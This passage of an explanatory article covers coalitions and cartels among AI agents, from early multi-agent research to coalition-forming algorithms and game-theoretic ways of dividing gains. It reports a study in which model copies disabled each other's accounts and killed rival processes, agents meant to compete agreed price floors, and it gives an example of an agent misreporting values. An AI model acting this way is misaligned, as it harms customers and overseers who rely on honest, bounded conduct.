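# Coalitions and cartels among very large numbers of AI agents: cooperation, bargaining and enforcement in multi-agent systems research

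## What are coalitions and cartels of agents, and what began in 1995?

In computer science, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, often with different owners and goals, acting in a shared environment. Agents that coordinate their actions for a joint gain form a coalition. A cartel is a coalition of competitors that restrains competition and gains at the expense of outsiders. Researchers have studied coalitions of software agents since the early 1990s, mostly to help them form. Cartels of agents became a practical concern later, once sellers let software set their prices. That concern now extends to LLM agents, which use the kind of large language model behind chatbots to make decisions.

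Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, acknowledged that their field had no agreed definition of an agent. They defined one as a computer system that senses and changes some environment, controls its own actions, and is flexible about how it meets its objectives. They did not count a thermostat as an agent because, although it senses a room and acts on it unaided, it is not flexible. By flexible, they meant that a system responds promptly to changes, takes the initiative, and deals with other agents and people, both to finish its own work and to help them with theirs. Coalitions depend on the ability to deal with other agents.

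### Pooling routes and fixing prices

In an invented example, three delivery companies serve the same town, and each has an agent that plans routes and sets the price per parcel. Working separately, each company spends 100 euros a day on its routes, and the vans cross the same streets half empty. The agents then swap parcels so that each van covers one district. The total daily cost falls from 300 euros to 210, and the agents divide the saving equally, 30 euros to each company. Customers pay the same prices as before. This is a coalition, and probably no one has good reason to object to it.

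Sandholm (1993) did much the same with real data in a system called TRACONET, which gave an agent to each dispatch centre of two companies whose delivery areas overlapped. Each agent planned its own routes, then announced a delivery to other centres, offering to pay at most what it estimated it would save by giving that delivery up. An agent that received the announcement worked out how much the delivery would add to its own costs, and bid that amount if it was below the maximum. The lowest bidder got the work. In one test, with five centres around Finland and a week of real deliveries, the price was halfway between the announced maximum and the bid. If one centre would save 40 by giving up a delivery and another could carry it for 24, the price would be 32 and each would gain 8.

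Sandholm reported considerable savings overall, though individual agents occasionally got contracts that lost them money. This happened because bids were binding and each agent priced each bid as if none of its other pending bids would succeed.

Suppose the three agents in the town now turn from routes to prices and agree to charge 7 euros a parcel instead of 5. They need a channel for proposals, some understanding of who gets what, and a way to notice when a member breaks the agreement, all of which they already have from the route-pooling scheme. They can exchange offers and acceptances in the same way wherever the gain comes from. Pooling routes saves the companies fuel and working hours, while the gain from raising prices comes from the customers. Someone who saw only that the agents exchanged messages and ended up richer could not tell the two agreements apart without finding out what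 happened to the people outside them. Real cases can also be mixed, since companies that pool their routes may cut their costs and raise their prices in the same month.

### Why competitors undercut each other, and why they might stop

The price agreement has a weakness. Suppose that only two prices are possible, and that daily profits come out like this:

| Prices | Daily profit of each agent (euros) |
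|---|---|
| All three charge 5 | 100 |
| All three charge 7 | 160 |
| One charges 5, two charge 7 | 220 for the cheap one, 40 for each of the others |
| Two charge 5, one charges 7 | 130 for each of the cheap ones, 40 for the other |

When all three agents charge 5, one that moves to 7 alone earns 40 instead of 100, so none has a reason to move. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. All three would earn more if they all charged 7, but that is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that drops to 5 alone raises its profit from 160 to 220. If the agents dealt with each other on only one day, a promise to charge 7 would be worth very little unless an outsider could enforce it.

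Delivery companies compete every day, however, so they are in a repeated game, in which participants face the same choice again and again and can respond to what the others did before. Suppose each agent follows the rule "charge 7 as long as everyone has charged 7 so far, and otherwise charge 5 for good". An agent that undercuts the others then gains 60 euros that day and loses 60 on every day that follows. Unless it gives very little weight to future profits, it does better to keep charging 7. The agents need no contract for this, and they may not even need to exchange a message. Economists use the term tacit collusion for cartel-like conduct that rests only on how rivals react to one another.

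If all the agents know which day is the last, the cartel unravels. No agent has a reason to hold the price on the final day, so none has a reason to hold it the day before, and so on back to the start. Repetition makes the cartel possible but does not guarantee it, because three agents that charge 5 every day forever are also in equilibrium. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether actual AI agents will end up at the high price. Repetition can also sustain harmless coalitions, since a company that carries a rival's parcels carelessly today can expect to carry none tomorrow.

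### The conference of 1995

In the early 1990s, several communities were working on such questions but mostly met separately. Wikipedia's *International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* traces the plan for a joint conference to an August 1993 meeting in Chambéry, France, between the leaders of three regional workshops, each of which drew fewer than 50 researchers. A year later Finin (1994), in *CFP*, circulated the call for papers, which named the three partners: the North American Distributed Artificial Intelligence community, the Japanese Multi-Agent and Cooperative Computing community, and the European group behind the workshops on Modelling Autonomous Agents in a Multi-Agent World. The First International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems, ICMAS-95, drew more than 500 people to San Francisco from 12 to 14 June 1995.

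Coalitions were a small part of the 1995 conference. In dblp's contents list for the proceedings, *ICMAS 1995*, one poster and one of the 53 full papers, Hirayama and Toyoda's *Forming Coalitions for Breaking Deadlocks*, mention coalitions in their titles. Other papers covered related subjects: Fischer and colleagues presented a model of cooperative transport scheduling, Sandholm and Lesser wrote on automated negotiation, and at least two papers dealt with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each side gains by letting the other down although both would do better by cooperating. No title mentions cartels or collusion. The call for papers asked for work on "cooperation, coordination, and conflict", but its list of topics did not include cooperation that harms a third party.

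Much of the important early work on coalitions appeared elsewhere. Shehory and Kraus presented theirs at the European workshop of 1993. The version published two years later, *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995), stated the condition on which most later work relies: a coalition forms only if each member gains more by joining than it could before. At AAAI-94, the American national conference on AI, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994) observed in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* that most research on negotiation had dealt with bargains between two agents, and moved on to coalitions. At the same conference, Ketchpel proposed a two-agent auction for cases where agents disagree about what a coalition will earn. At IJCAI-95, the main international AI conference, Sandholm and Lesser (1995) returned to delivery routes in *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational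 Agents*. Working out the best plan takes computing time, and they showed that the cost of that time affects which coalitions are worth forming and whether they last. 1995 is therefore a convenient date for when the field began to meet as one, but several of its ideas are older.

In 2002, the fifth ICMAS joined with the sixth International Conference on Autonomous Agents and the ninth International Workshop on Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages to form AAMAS, which met in Bologna (AAMAS, *Past Events*). AAMAS has met every year since and is still the field's main venue.

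### One goal or several

The call for papers of 1994 covered agents "having common goals or goals that are distinct", a distinction that recurs throughout the literature. Agents with a common goal usually have one designer. Sandholm's system built on the contract net, an older method for such agents, in which a manager announces a task and picks a contractor from the replies. The contract net was first applied to a simulated network of acoustic sensors whose agents were entirely cooperative, so a manager could choose the best-placed contractor without paying it. Sandholm added costs and prices because the dispatch centres belonged to different companies, which would not carry each other's parcels without payment.

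*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents share a goal if they win or lose as a team, but not if they want the same prize and only one can win it. Common goals are therefore rarer than they may seem. Agents that have one must still work out who should do what and who knows what. Self-interested agents must also agree on how to divide the gain, and they need some reason to trust that the others will keep to the deal.

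The three delivery agents are self-interested in the sense that each acts for its own company. If one company bought the other two, the agents could pool their routes without bargaining over how to split the savings. The town would also have only one seller, which could charge 7 euros without worrying about a rival undercutting it.

### Agents of many owners

For most of the field's history, agents that bargained for rival owners were confined to laboratories. This is changing gradually. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes most current systems as teams of agents under a single actor, with more complex systems of many owners only beginning to appear. In *Project Deal*, an Anthropic experiment of April 2026, each participant told an interviewer program what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how their agent should bargain. An agent running on Anthropic's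 Claude models then traded for them with the other participants' agents. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week, as NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reported, and people stepped in again only to hand over the goods. Anthropic supplied all the models and ran the marketplace, so this was not yet an open market.

Rules are harder to apply when agents have different owners. A company can train, instruct and monitor its own agent. But Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) argue in *Guardrails Between Agents* that when agents of different parties meet, no party can rely on the guardrails the others have put on their own agents.

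Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and what people want from them. One kind is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one of their demonstrations, two AI models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Models without special training failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When the researchers trained one model to pull over to the right, as is the convention in America, and the other to pull over to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and are long out of date, but two agents would not know which convention to follow just because they were better at driving.

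Conflict, in their usage, means any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the other two. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that found and stopped rival processes. With Mythos 5, the most peaceful model in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

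Collusion, which includes cartels, is cooperation that people do not want, typically in secret and at someone else's expense. In the same Anthropic study, agents meant to compete on price soon agreed on price floors. Hammond and colleagues warn that familiar legal ideas may fit such agents badly. Intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program, and existing law may not cover what it does. The line between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion may also blur when machines can signal in ways that people would not recognise as communication.

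The boundary between conflict and collusion depends on whose interests count. If only the agents matter, the three delivery agents charging 5 euros a parcel are in conflict, since all three would earn more at 7. If customers matter, this is ordinary competition, and the move to 7 is the failure. Training agents to cooperate better with one another should therefore help with the first two problems, but it could well make the third worse.

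On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research funder, announced a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that the work is needed because "millions of AI agents" built by different organisations will soon communicate, negotiate and trade with one another, while most safety evaluations still examine one model at a time. The funders asked for realistic test environments, studies of how large populations of agents behave and fail, stress tests of agents' identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do together. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. The largest grants are $1 million over one or two years.

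## How can many agents work out who should team up with whom?

Three delivery companies can all pool their routes, form one of three pairs, or stay apart, and anyone could compare those five options by hand. With more agents, there are soon too many options for any computer to compare. Much of the research on coalitions since 1995 has been about shortening this comparison.

Most of that research starts from a characteristic function, a table or rule that gives the total value each possible coalition can earn. A coalition structure divides all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one, and its value is the sum of its coalitions' values. Coalition structure generation is the problem of finding the structure with the highest value. In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) distinguished this problem from solving each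 coalition's own planning problem and from dividing the gain among the members. They acknowledged that these tasks interact, since an agent's choice of coalition depends on the share it would get there.

### Four companies and fifteen structures

Suppose there are four delivery companies, A, B, C and D, and each earns 30 euros a day alone. In this invented example the pairs earn 90 (AB), 80 (AC), 80 (BD), 65 (AD), 55 (BC) and 50 (CD). The threes earn 115 (ABD), 110 (ABC), 100 (ACD) and 95 (BCD), and all four together earn 130. The 15 possible structures then have these values:

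| Sizes of the coalitions | Structures and their daily values (euros) |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABCD 130 |
| 3 and 1 | ABD–C 145, ABC–D 140, ACD–B 130, BCD–A 125 |
| 2 and 2 | AC–BD 160, AB–CD 140, AD–BC 120 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | AB–C–D 150, AC–B–D 140, BD–A–C 140, AD–B–C 125, BC–A–D 115, CD–A–B 110 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | A–B–C–D 120 |

The best structure pairs A with C and B with D, even though A and B are the most valuable pair. A method that starts by pairing A and B can reach a value of at most 150.

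The four do not all join up, because merging can reduce what agents earn. C and D, for instance, earn 60 apart and only 50 together. Game theorists had mostly studied superadditive games, in which two coalitions never lose by merging, so the coalition of everyone is always a best answer. They usually argued that a merged coalition can at worst go on doing what its parts did before. Sandholm and colleagues replied that merging also brings more messages, a harder joint planning problem, and "possible anti-trust penalties".

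A characteristic function also assumes that a coalition's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do. This is nearly true of route pooling but not of price fixing. In the earlier price example, two agents that charge 7 euros a parcel earn 80 euros a day between them if the third charges 5, and 320 if the third also charges 7, so no single number describes what the pair is worth. Sandholm and colleagues thought that many practical problems fit the simpler model, but said that not all do. The literature also calls the sum of the agents' values "social welfare", which can mislead because the sum leaves out the customers. A program that maximised it would ignore the harm a cartel does to them.

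### How fast the problem grows

With four agents, there are 15 possible coalitions and 15 possible structures. Each additional agent roughly doubles the number of coalitions, because every old coalition can now form with or without the new agent. The number of structures grows much faster, because the new agent can join any coalition in any old structure or stay alone.

| Agents (n) | Possible coalitions (2ⁿ − 1) | Coalition structures | 3ⁿ |
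|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 27 | 134,217,727 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.6 × 10¹² |

A computer that checked a million structures a second would need about 20 months to check every possible structure for 20 agents. Ignoring some coalitions is risky, because one left out might be worth more than all the others combined. Sandholm and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete when the input lists only the coalitions that are worth something. Unless P equals NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length.

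### Exact answers by dynamic programming

Dynamic programming saves time by finding the best way to divide every small group of agents, storing the result, and reusing it to divide larger groups.

In the example, the program starts with the pairs. A and B earn 90 together and 60 apart, so it stores 90. C and D do better apart, so it stores 60 and records the split, and it does the same for B and C. For the group of A, B and C, it compares the 110 they earn as one coalition with the stored values for each way of cutting the group in two: 120 for AB and C, 110 for AC and B, and 90 for BC and A. It stores 120. For all four agents, it compares the 130 they earn as one coalition with the seven possible cuts, and the best result is 160, from AC and BD.

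In each comparison, an agent is either outside the group, in the first part of the cut, or in the second part, so n agents require about 3ⁿ steps. For four agents, this is more work than listing all 15 structures. For 20 agents, it takes about 3.5 billion steps, far fewer than the 52 trillion structures that would otherwise have to be listed.

In 2024 the fastest version took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and 3,390 seconds, just under an hour, for 27 (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search*). Each extra agent roughly tripled the time. If that continued, 40 agents would take about 170 years, and the tables would have over a trillion entries each. A program of this kind also gives no usable answer until it finishes.

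### How little searching is enough for a guarantee?

Agents that cannot wait for the best coalition structure might accept a good one if they know how much worse than the best it could be. Sandholm and colleagues asked how few structures a program can examine and still guarantee any such limit.

They examined the coalition of everyone and every division into exactly two coalitions. That makes 1 + 7 = 8 structures for four agents and 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n agents. Every possible coalition appears in exactly one of these structures. Let v be the value of the most valuable single coalition. Since no coalition has a negative value, the structure that contains this one is worth at least v. The best possible structure has at most n coalitions, each worth at most v, so it is worth at most n × v. The best structure examined is therefore worth at least one nth of the best possible one.

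No smaller search is enough, because any coalition the program has not examined could have an enormous value. A different selection of the same size also fails, because a program that leaves out the division into P and Q must examine P and Q in two separate structures, which increases the total number it examines.

The search guarantees only 25% of the best value for four agents and 5% for 20. An example shows that the guarantee for this search cannot be higher. Suppose each agent earns 1 alone and every larger coalition earns nothing. Keeping all the agents apart is then worth n, but the search finds only structures worth 1 or 0. If the program also examines the structure in which every agent is alone, it finds the best structure in this example, and the general guarantee roughly doubles. After that, the guarantee rises slowly. For 24 agents, the first 8,388,609 structures guarantee 8.3%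 of the best value. Another 119 million raise this to 16.7%, and a further 22 trillion to 25%. These figures come from Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, who add that the guarantee never passes 50% until the program has searched everything.

The minimum search the theorem requires is feasible for small groups. For 20 agents, it covers only 0.0000010% of the structures. For 100 agents, it covers about 6 × 10²⁹ structures, too many for any program to search, however well written. A guarantee for a group that large therefore requires knowing something about the values in advance, for example that large coalitions are never worthwhile.

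### Sorting the structures by size

Rahwan and colleagues wanted an anytime algorithm, a program that someone could stop at any time but that would find the best structure if left to finish. Their algorithm first appeared in a journal in 2009. Sandholm and colleagues' method was also an anytime algorithm, but it had to examine every structure to be certain of finding the best one.

The newer algorithm groups structures by the sizes of their coalitions, as the rows of the table of fifteen do. For 24 agents there are only 1,575 groups, compared with about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ structures. The program reads through the coalition values once and calculates a ceiling and an average for each group. The ceiling is the sum of the highest values found for each coalition size in the group. The average value of the group's structures is the sum of the average coalition values for those sizes. The best structure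 in a group must be worth at least the group's average, so the program has a floor for every group before it examines any structure.

In the example, pairs have a maximum of 90 and an average of 70, so the group "2 and 2" has a ceiling of 180 and a floor of 140. The ceiling is unattainable because it counts AB twice, but no structure in the group can exceed it. All four together can reach only 130 and everyone apart only 120, so the program drops both groups immediately. If it then searches the group with the highest ceiling, it examines three structures and finds AC–BD at 160. The remaining groups have ceilings of 145 and 150, both below 160, so the search ends. Within a larger group, the program builds structures one coalition at a time and abandons a partial structure once even its best possible completion could not beat the best complete structure so far.

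For 27 agents, this method found the best structure in 0.175% of the time that the fastest earlier exact method needed, so a two-hour run would take about 13 seconds. It can also be stopped early. The first solution was usually guaranteed to be worth at least 40% of the best, and with 25 agents and the hardest test values, the program reached 90% after about a tenth of the full running time.

These results are for random numbers, however, and depend heavily on how the numbers are drawn. Rahwan and colleagues showed that the standard test distributions were biased for this problem, and introduced another. If the ceilings are close together, the program can discard very little, and in the worst case it must check every structure, which is far slower than dynamic programming. Later exact methods, including the one Taguelmimt and colleagues presented in 2024, therefore run both approaches side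 by side, though their worst-case running time still grows as 3ⁿ.

### A limit on coalition size

*Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995) describes a way for agents to form groups to carry out a set of tasks. It needs less computation than searching for the best grouping, but it may not find the best one. The agents do the calculation themselves, with no central computer, and consider only coalitions up to a fixed size. With a limit of five, 20 agents have 21,699 coalitions to evaluate instead of more than a million. With a limit of three, 1,000 agents have about 167 million, which is a lot but may still be feasible.

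The agents divide the possible coalitions among themselves, and each calculates the values of its share. They then compare the best coalitions they have found. The best one forms, its members drop out, and the remaining agents repeat the process. This method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without looking further ahead. In the four-company example, with a limit of two members per coalition, AB forms first because it earns the most per member. C and D then stay apart. The total is 150, or 94% of the best possible total.

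Shehory and Kraus proved a ratio bound, which limits how much worse the result can be than the best possible one. The bound borrows from a classic result on covering a set of items with groups at the lowest cost. In the standard form, given in algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*, greedy choice costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the minimum, where k is the number of items in the largest group. If coalitions are limited to five agents, the bound is about 2.28 times the minimum, however many agents there are in total.

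As Rahwan and colleagues point out, the bound compares the result only with the best that the size limit allows. If the real gain lies in a coalition of ten, a method limited to coalitions of five has no guarantee of coming close to it, so the bound does not contradict the 1999 theorem. A bound on cost also does not guarantee a profit. Suppose a set of deliveries brings in 200 euros and the cheapest division of the work costs 100. A division that costs 228 is within the bound but loses 28 euros.

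*Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998), a longer version of the same work, added simulations and an implementation in a working agent system. It also allowed agents to belong to several coalitions at once, which suits a company that can serve two partners on the same day.

### Markets with thousands of buyers

In *Coalition formation for large-scale electronic markets*, Lerman and Shehory (2000) proposed doing without the search altogether. They thought existing methods might work for dozens of agents but not for the thousands they expected in online trade. They borrowed their approach from physics, where researchers can predict how particles clump together without tracking any single particle.

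The agents are buyers who all want the same product. Each goes to a randomly chosen vendor and asks the price. Every additional buyer in a vendor's group order lowers the price for all members by a fixed amount, so a newcomer can infer from a low price that a coalition already exists there. A buyer joins by placing an order and leaves by withdrawing it before the group order closes. The buyers do not negotiate or need to know anything about the rest of the market. Vendors offer the discount because bulk sales save them money, so the arrangement is closer to pooling routes than to fixing prices.

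Lerman and Shehory did not simulate the buyers one by one. They wrote one equation for each coalition size. If r₁ is the number of lone buyers, r₂ the number of pairs and so on, the number of threes changes at the rate

D × r₁ × (r₂ − r₃) − B × r₃ + B × r₄

where D says how readily lone buyers meet and join coalitions, and B how often a coalition loses a member. The number of threes goes up when a lone buyer joins a pair or someone leaves a four, and down when a three gains or loses a member. With a maximum coalition size of six, six equations describe the market whether it has a hundred buyers or a million.

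How much buyers save depends on whether they can leave a coalition after joining it. If nobody ever leaves, the average buyer saves 2.00 price steps out of a possible 5. Most buyers end up in pairs and threes, because lone buyers pair off quickly and none are left to join the small coalitions. If buyers leave at a relative rate of one in a million, small coalitions slowly give way to large ones and the average saving rises to 4.87 steps. This takes about a billion units of time, whereas a market with very frequent leaving settles in ten. A moderate rate is probably the sensible choice. At one in a hundred, the paper's steady-state formula gives an average saving of about 4.0 steps, and the market gets there far sooner.

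Lerman and Shehory achieve this by assuming that all buyers are identical, want one product and follow one rule. Their model therefore leaves out the question of who suits whom, which was the whole difficulty for A, B, C and D. The equations predict how many coalitions of each size there will be, but not who is in them. A later and more general treatment, *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019), lets any two coalitions merge and any coalition split. As the number of small players grows, their behaviour approaches that described by a set of equations named after the physicist Smoluchowski. The rates of merging and splitting may also depend on the choices of one large player, who can then influence which coalitions grow without dealing with their members one at a time.

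### Searching among hundreds or thousands of different agents

When the agents differ, a program still has to search, with no guarantee on the result. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fastest exact method can handle only 30 to 40 agents. The paper's own algorithm, SALDAE, handles hundreds or thousands.

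SALDAE starts from a structure and generates its neighbours, the structures it can reach by splitting one coalition or merging two. It then moves to the most valuable structure it has generated but not yet explored, and records the best one found so far. A search that accepted only improvements would often get stuck. In the four-company example, AB–C–D is worth 150, and its four neighbours are worth only 145, 140, 140 and 120. The best structure is three moves away. The search has to split A from B, which lowers the value to 120, then join A with C (140) and B with D (160).

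SALDAE escapes such traps in several ways. It keeps lists of less promising structures and returns to them when the more promising ones yield no improvement. Whenever it finds a new best structure, it also checks the structures along a chain of splits and mergers linking it to the previous best, in case one of them is better still. It runs several searches in parallel from different starting points, with rules that keep them from exploring the same structure twice.

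On problems with 4 to 20 agents, where an exact program could find the best grouping, SALDAE also found it in 65.86% of runs on average, compared with 17.36% and 6.48% for the two rival methods. SALDAE's success rate ranged from 26% to 100%, depending on the distribution used to generate the coalition values. When it missed the best grouping, it often came very close, and on four of the harder distributions its result was still worth more than 99% of the best.

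For problems with hundreds of agents, the best possible grouping is unknown, so Taguelmimt and colleagues measured how much each method improved on leaving every agent alone, and divided that by the improvement of the most successful method in the test. SALDAE did as well as or better than the other methods in most of these tests, including one modelled on organising hundreds of rescue workers into teams. A top score shows only that SALDAE did best among the methods tested. Its result could be 99% of the best possible or 30%, and by the 1999 theorem no feasible search could determine which for arbitrary values. The result may still be good enough for agents that only need to be better off than before.

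### Values that someone has to report

All of these search methods need coalition values. With 1,000 agents there are too many values to list, so a program must calculate each one when it needs it, using facts about costs and abilities that often only the agents know. Most of the literature assumes that agents report these facts truthfully.

Researchers noticed the problem early but dealt with only parts of it. Sandholm and colleagues considered agents that share the work of searching but would rather look for structures that favor themselves. They proposed assigning portions of the search at random and adding an enforcement mechanism that gives each agent an incentive to search exactly its own portion. Their proposal assumes that every agent knows the coalition values, and they conceded that agents might make new deals outside the procedure, which its designer could not prevent. Lerman and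 Shehory noted in a footnote that vendors might lie about prices, and relied on buyers asking one another and on the damage to a liar's reputation. It is still common to assume that agents are honest. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026), for example, proves that its process of joining and leaving settles down, but only on the condition that participants' signals are truthful.

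A small lie can change the outcome. Suppose the four companies give their figures to a program that picks the best structure, and each coalition splits its earnings equally among its members. In AC–BD each company gets 40 euros a day. A would get 45 in a coalition with B, so it reports that A and C together can earn only 65 euros instead of 80. That makes AC–BD appear to be worth 145, while AB–C–D is worth 150, so the program chooses AB–C–D. A and B gain 5 euros each, C and D lose 10 each, and the total falls from 160 to 150. C may well dispute A's figure, but the program cannot tell which company is right.

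## How are the gains divided, and when does a coalition hold?

Suppose all four companies report honest figures and the program picks AC–BD, worth 160 euros a day. The coalitions can still break up over how the money is divided. An equal split gives each company 40 euros, but A and B could leave and earn 90 together, or 45 each. If C and D each give 5 euros to their partner, A and B get 45 each and C and D get 35 each. No company or group can then earn more by leaving, and C and D still get more than the 30 each would earn alone.

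### The core and the Shapley value

Now take three companies, and count only what they save compared with working alone. One company by itself saves nothing, any two save 90 euros a day, and all three save 120. Write v(S) for the value of a group S, N for the group of all n agents, and xᵢ for what agent i receives. The core is the set of payoff divisions under which no group would earn more by leaving:

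x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = v(N), and for every group S, the members' payoffs add up to at least v(S).

In the example, each pair of companies must get at least 90 between them. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts each company twice, so the total must be at least half of 270, or 135. The companies have only 120, so the core is empty, and some pair can improve on any agreement. If each company takes 40, A and B can leave and take 45 each. C, which now has nothing, can offer A 50 and keep 40. B can then offer C 45, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely.

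If all three save 150 instead, a division of 50 each is in the core, because every pair already gets 100. So is any other division of the 150 in which no company gets more than 60, such as 60, 60 and 30. The core excludes divisions that some group would reject, but it may leave many others to bargain over.

When the core is empty, an outsider can pay the members to stay together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest extra payment that keeps every group from leaving. Here it is 15 euros a day, which a town might pay if it wanted fewer vans on its streets. An outsider could also pay to break a coalition up. If the companies save 150 euros a day and take 50 each, any pair gets 100 by staying and could save 90 by itself, so it would leave for a little more than 10 euros a day.

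The Shapley value answers a different question, namely what each agent contributes. It pays each agent its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining:

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i)].

In the example with 120, the company that joins first adds nothing, the second adds 90, and the last adds 30. Each company takes each position in two of the six possible orders, so its average is (0 + 90 + 30) / 3 = 40. In the example with 150, the last company adds 60 instead of 30, so the average is 50.

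Every game with a characteristic function has exactly one Shapley value, which makes it convenient for a program, but agents may still want to leave, even when the core is not empty. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which a task worth 1 needs skill a and either b or c, and three agents each have a different one of these skills. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the holder of a and 1/6 to each of the others. The only division in the core gives everything to the holder of a. If the holder of b received anything, the other two could do the task without that agent and split what it would have received.

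### The kernel

Early multi-agent researchers wanted a division of the gains that agents could calculate and that would exist even when the core was empty. Several chose the kernel, which game theorists had introduced in 1965. *A Polynomial Kernel-Oriented Coalition Algorithm for Rational Information Agents* (Klusch and Shehory, ICMAS 1996) applied it to agents that searched databases for paying customers. Coalition members could access one another's data.

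The kernel compares the threats that two members of the same coalition can make against each other. Suppose A, B and C save 120 euros together and divide it 60, 40 and 20. C's best alternative without A is to join B. That pair would save 90 euros and currently gets 60, an excess of 30. A's best alternative without C is also to join B, but that pair would save 90 euros and currently gets 100, an excess of −10. C's threat is stronger, so C can demand half the difference between the two excesses, 20 euros, from A. The division becomes 40, 40 and 40.

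A division is in the kernel when no member of a coalition has a stronger threat against another, unless the weaker one already gets no more than it could earn alone. Members that contribute the same therefore receive the same. A division of 40 each is in the kernel because the threats are equal, even though every pair could still gain 10 by leaving. The condition applies only between members of the same coalition, so the division in which A and B share 90 equally and C gets nothing is also in the kernel.

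Klusch and Shehory's agents start alone. In each round, every coalition ranks possible partners, calculates a kernel division for each merger, and sends proposals. The agents adopt one of the accepted proposals, and the process repeats until no coalition accepts another merger or time runs out. To keep the computation manageable, the agents consider only coalitions up to a fixed size and accept a division close enough to the kernel.

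The number of steps for each agent then grows as n³ times the number of coalitions considered. This growth is polynomial, but the number can still be very large. With 1,000 agents and coalitions of at most three, each agent needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ steps, up to a constant factor, which would take more than five years at a billion steps a second. The process may also end with one division even though another would make every agent better off.

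Klusch and Shehory's system relied on rules as well as the kernel to hold these coalitions together. Agents could not break a coalition once it was final, and the system released payments and data only then. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* similarly notes that a related protocol by Shehory and Kraus guarantees kernel stability if agents follow it, but that "nothing necessarily motivates them to do so".

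### Too many groups to check

A program can look for a division in the core by calculating the smallest total payment that would leave no group better off outside. For the three companies, this is 135. If the coalition earns less than this, the core is empty. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) sets out the calculation as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with one condition for every possible group. There are more than a million conditions for 20 agents and more than a trillion for 40. The Shapley value also depends on every possible group.

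The agents could divide up the work of working out what each coalition is worth. But *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) points out that a self-interested agent has no incentive to accurately value a coalition it will never join.

The length of the list is not the only difficulty. Deng and Papadimitriou studied games with a very short description. Each pair of agents has a link with a number on it, and a group is worth the sum of the numbers on the links between its members. For 20 agents, 190 numbers determine the values of all of the roughly one million groups.

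The Shapley value is easy to calculate in these games. A link adds its value when the second of its two agents joins, and each agent joins second in half of all possible orders, so each gets half the link's value. If no link is negative, this division is also in the core, because every group already receives both halves of all its internal links. If some links are negative, as they might be between companies that get in each other's way, a group may gain by leaving some members behind, and there are very many groups to check.

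Deng and Papadimitriou proved that checking whether a division is in the core of such a game is co-NP-complete, and so is checking that the core contains at least one division. Naming one group that would gain by leaving is enough to show that a division is not in the core, but nobody knows a comparably short way to show that no such group exists. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, showed that checking the kernel is probably harder still, because it belongs with problems that may require solving a long series of NP-complete problems, each depending on the earlier answers.

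Greco and colleagues also found that the checks stay in the same complexity classes even when finding the value of a single coalition means solving a hard routing problem. The core becomes easy to check when the links form a tree or something close to one, so that most agents deal with only a few others. The kernel also becomes easy to check in this case if the numbers on the links are not too large.

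These are worst-case results, and many real coalitions may be easier. Even when some members would gain by leaving together, a large coalition might last for a long time only because those members have not found each other.

### When planning costs money

In Sandholm and Lesser's 1995 model, computing time costs money, so each coalition improves its plan only while the improvement is worth more than the computing time. A coalition's value therefore depends on its algorithm, especially on how fast the algorithm improves the plan. The discussion so far has treated that value as fixed, as if finding the best plan cost nothing.

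Computing time can change who should team up. In an invented example, one hour of computing gives each of two companies a route plan that costs 100 euros, for a total of 200 euros. A joint plan costs 210 euros after one hour of computing and 170 after ten.

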